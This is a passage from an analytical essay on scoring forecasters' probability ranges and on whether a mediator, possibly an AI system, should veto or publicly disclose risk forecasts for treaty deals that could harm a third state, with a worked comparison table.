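With a multiplier of 10, a forecaster gets the lowest average score by giving an honest 80% range. Raising the top of the range by one unit always adds 1 to the score, but subtracts 10 if the result is higher still. This lowers the average score only while the chance of a result above the top exceeds 10%. The same applies at the bottom, so the best range leaves a 10% chance beyond each end.

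The score does not work for a single deal like D. The range of 2 to 16 describes expected harm, but C will actually lose either 0 or 40 units. Both results lie outside the range, so it would score 34 or 254 however good the forecast was. The committee could instead score the range against the average loss over many deals. If 25 out of 100 deals like D led to an attack, the average loss would be 10 units and the range would score 14. If 50 did, the average loss would be 20 units and the range would score 54. For a single deal, the committee could score forecasts of something that varies more smoothly, such as the number of troops near C's border after a year.

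Disclosure makes this kind of checking easier than a veto does, because some deals with high forecasts will go ahead. The screener still won't learn how deals would have turned out if the parties abandon them because of the forecast.

Scoring does not guarantee good ranges. McMahon and colleagues paid participants more for narrower ranges that still contained the true value, which is close to an interval score, and told them to pick bounds that would almost certainly contain it. Even so, 65–75% of participants gave ranges narrower than the range that had contained the middle half of past inflation. A treaty forecaster would also wait years for a score, and might care less about it than about pleasing whoever pays for the next forecast.

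### When the parties can change mediators

Suppose a mediator follows the range-based worst-case rule and refuses to help with D. The two states can take their draft to another mediator. If they are using an AI system, switching to a different one may take only a few minutes. D then goes ahead, and C may never see the forecast.

Now suppose the mediator publishes the range and carries on, and C responds by spending 1 unit on defences that reduce its risk by a quarter. The table compares the average results in units, assuming that C learns nothing if the parties switch:

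| Probability of harm without defences | Veto, parties never switch | Veto, parties switch half the time | Veto, parties always switch | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | +4 | +8 | +7.5 |
| 0.15 | 0 | +2 | +4 | +4.5 |
| 0.40 | 0 | −3 | −6 | −3 |

At a probability of 0.40, the veto is better only if the parties would switch less than half the time. At 0.15, disclosure is better however often they switch. These results depend heavily on C's defences. If C could do nothing, disclosure at 0.40 would lose the full 6 units, and a veto that held even occasionally would be better.

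A mediator's veto can also be useful as a threat, but only to win concessions that the parties would find less burdensome than switching mediators. If they would lose 3 units to delay by finding a new mediator and 2 by accepting border observers, they would do better to accept the observers. If they can switch without loss, they can refuse. A treaty body with legal power over both states is much harder to escape, so its veto deserves more weight than a mediator's.

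Parties can also avoid disclosure by choosing a discreet mediator from the start. But once a range is public, they cannot remove it by changing mediators. If they keep the forecast secret but publish the text of the deal, C can commission its own forecast. AI has made forecasts much cheaper, although AI systems still seem weaker on conditional questions like the one D raises.
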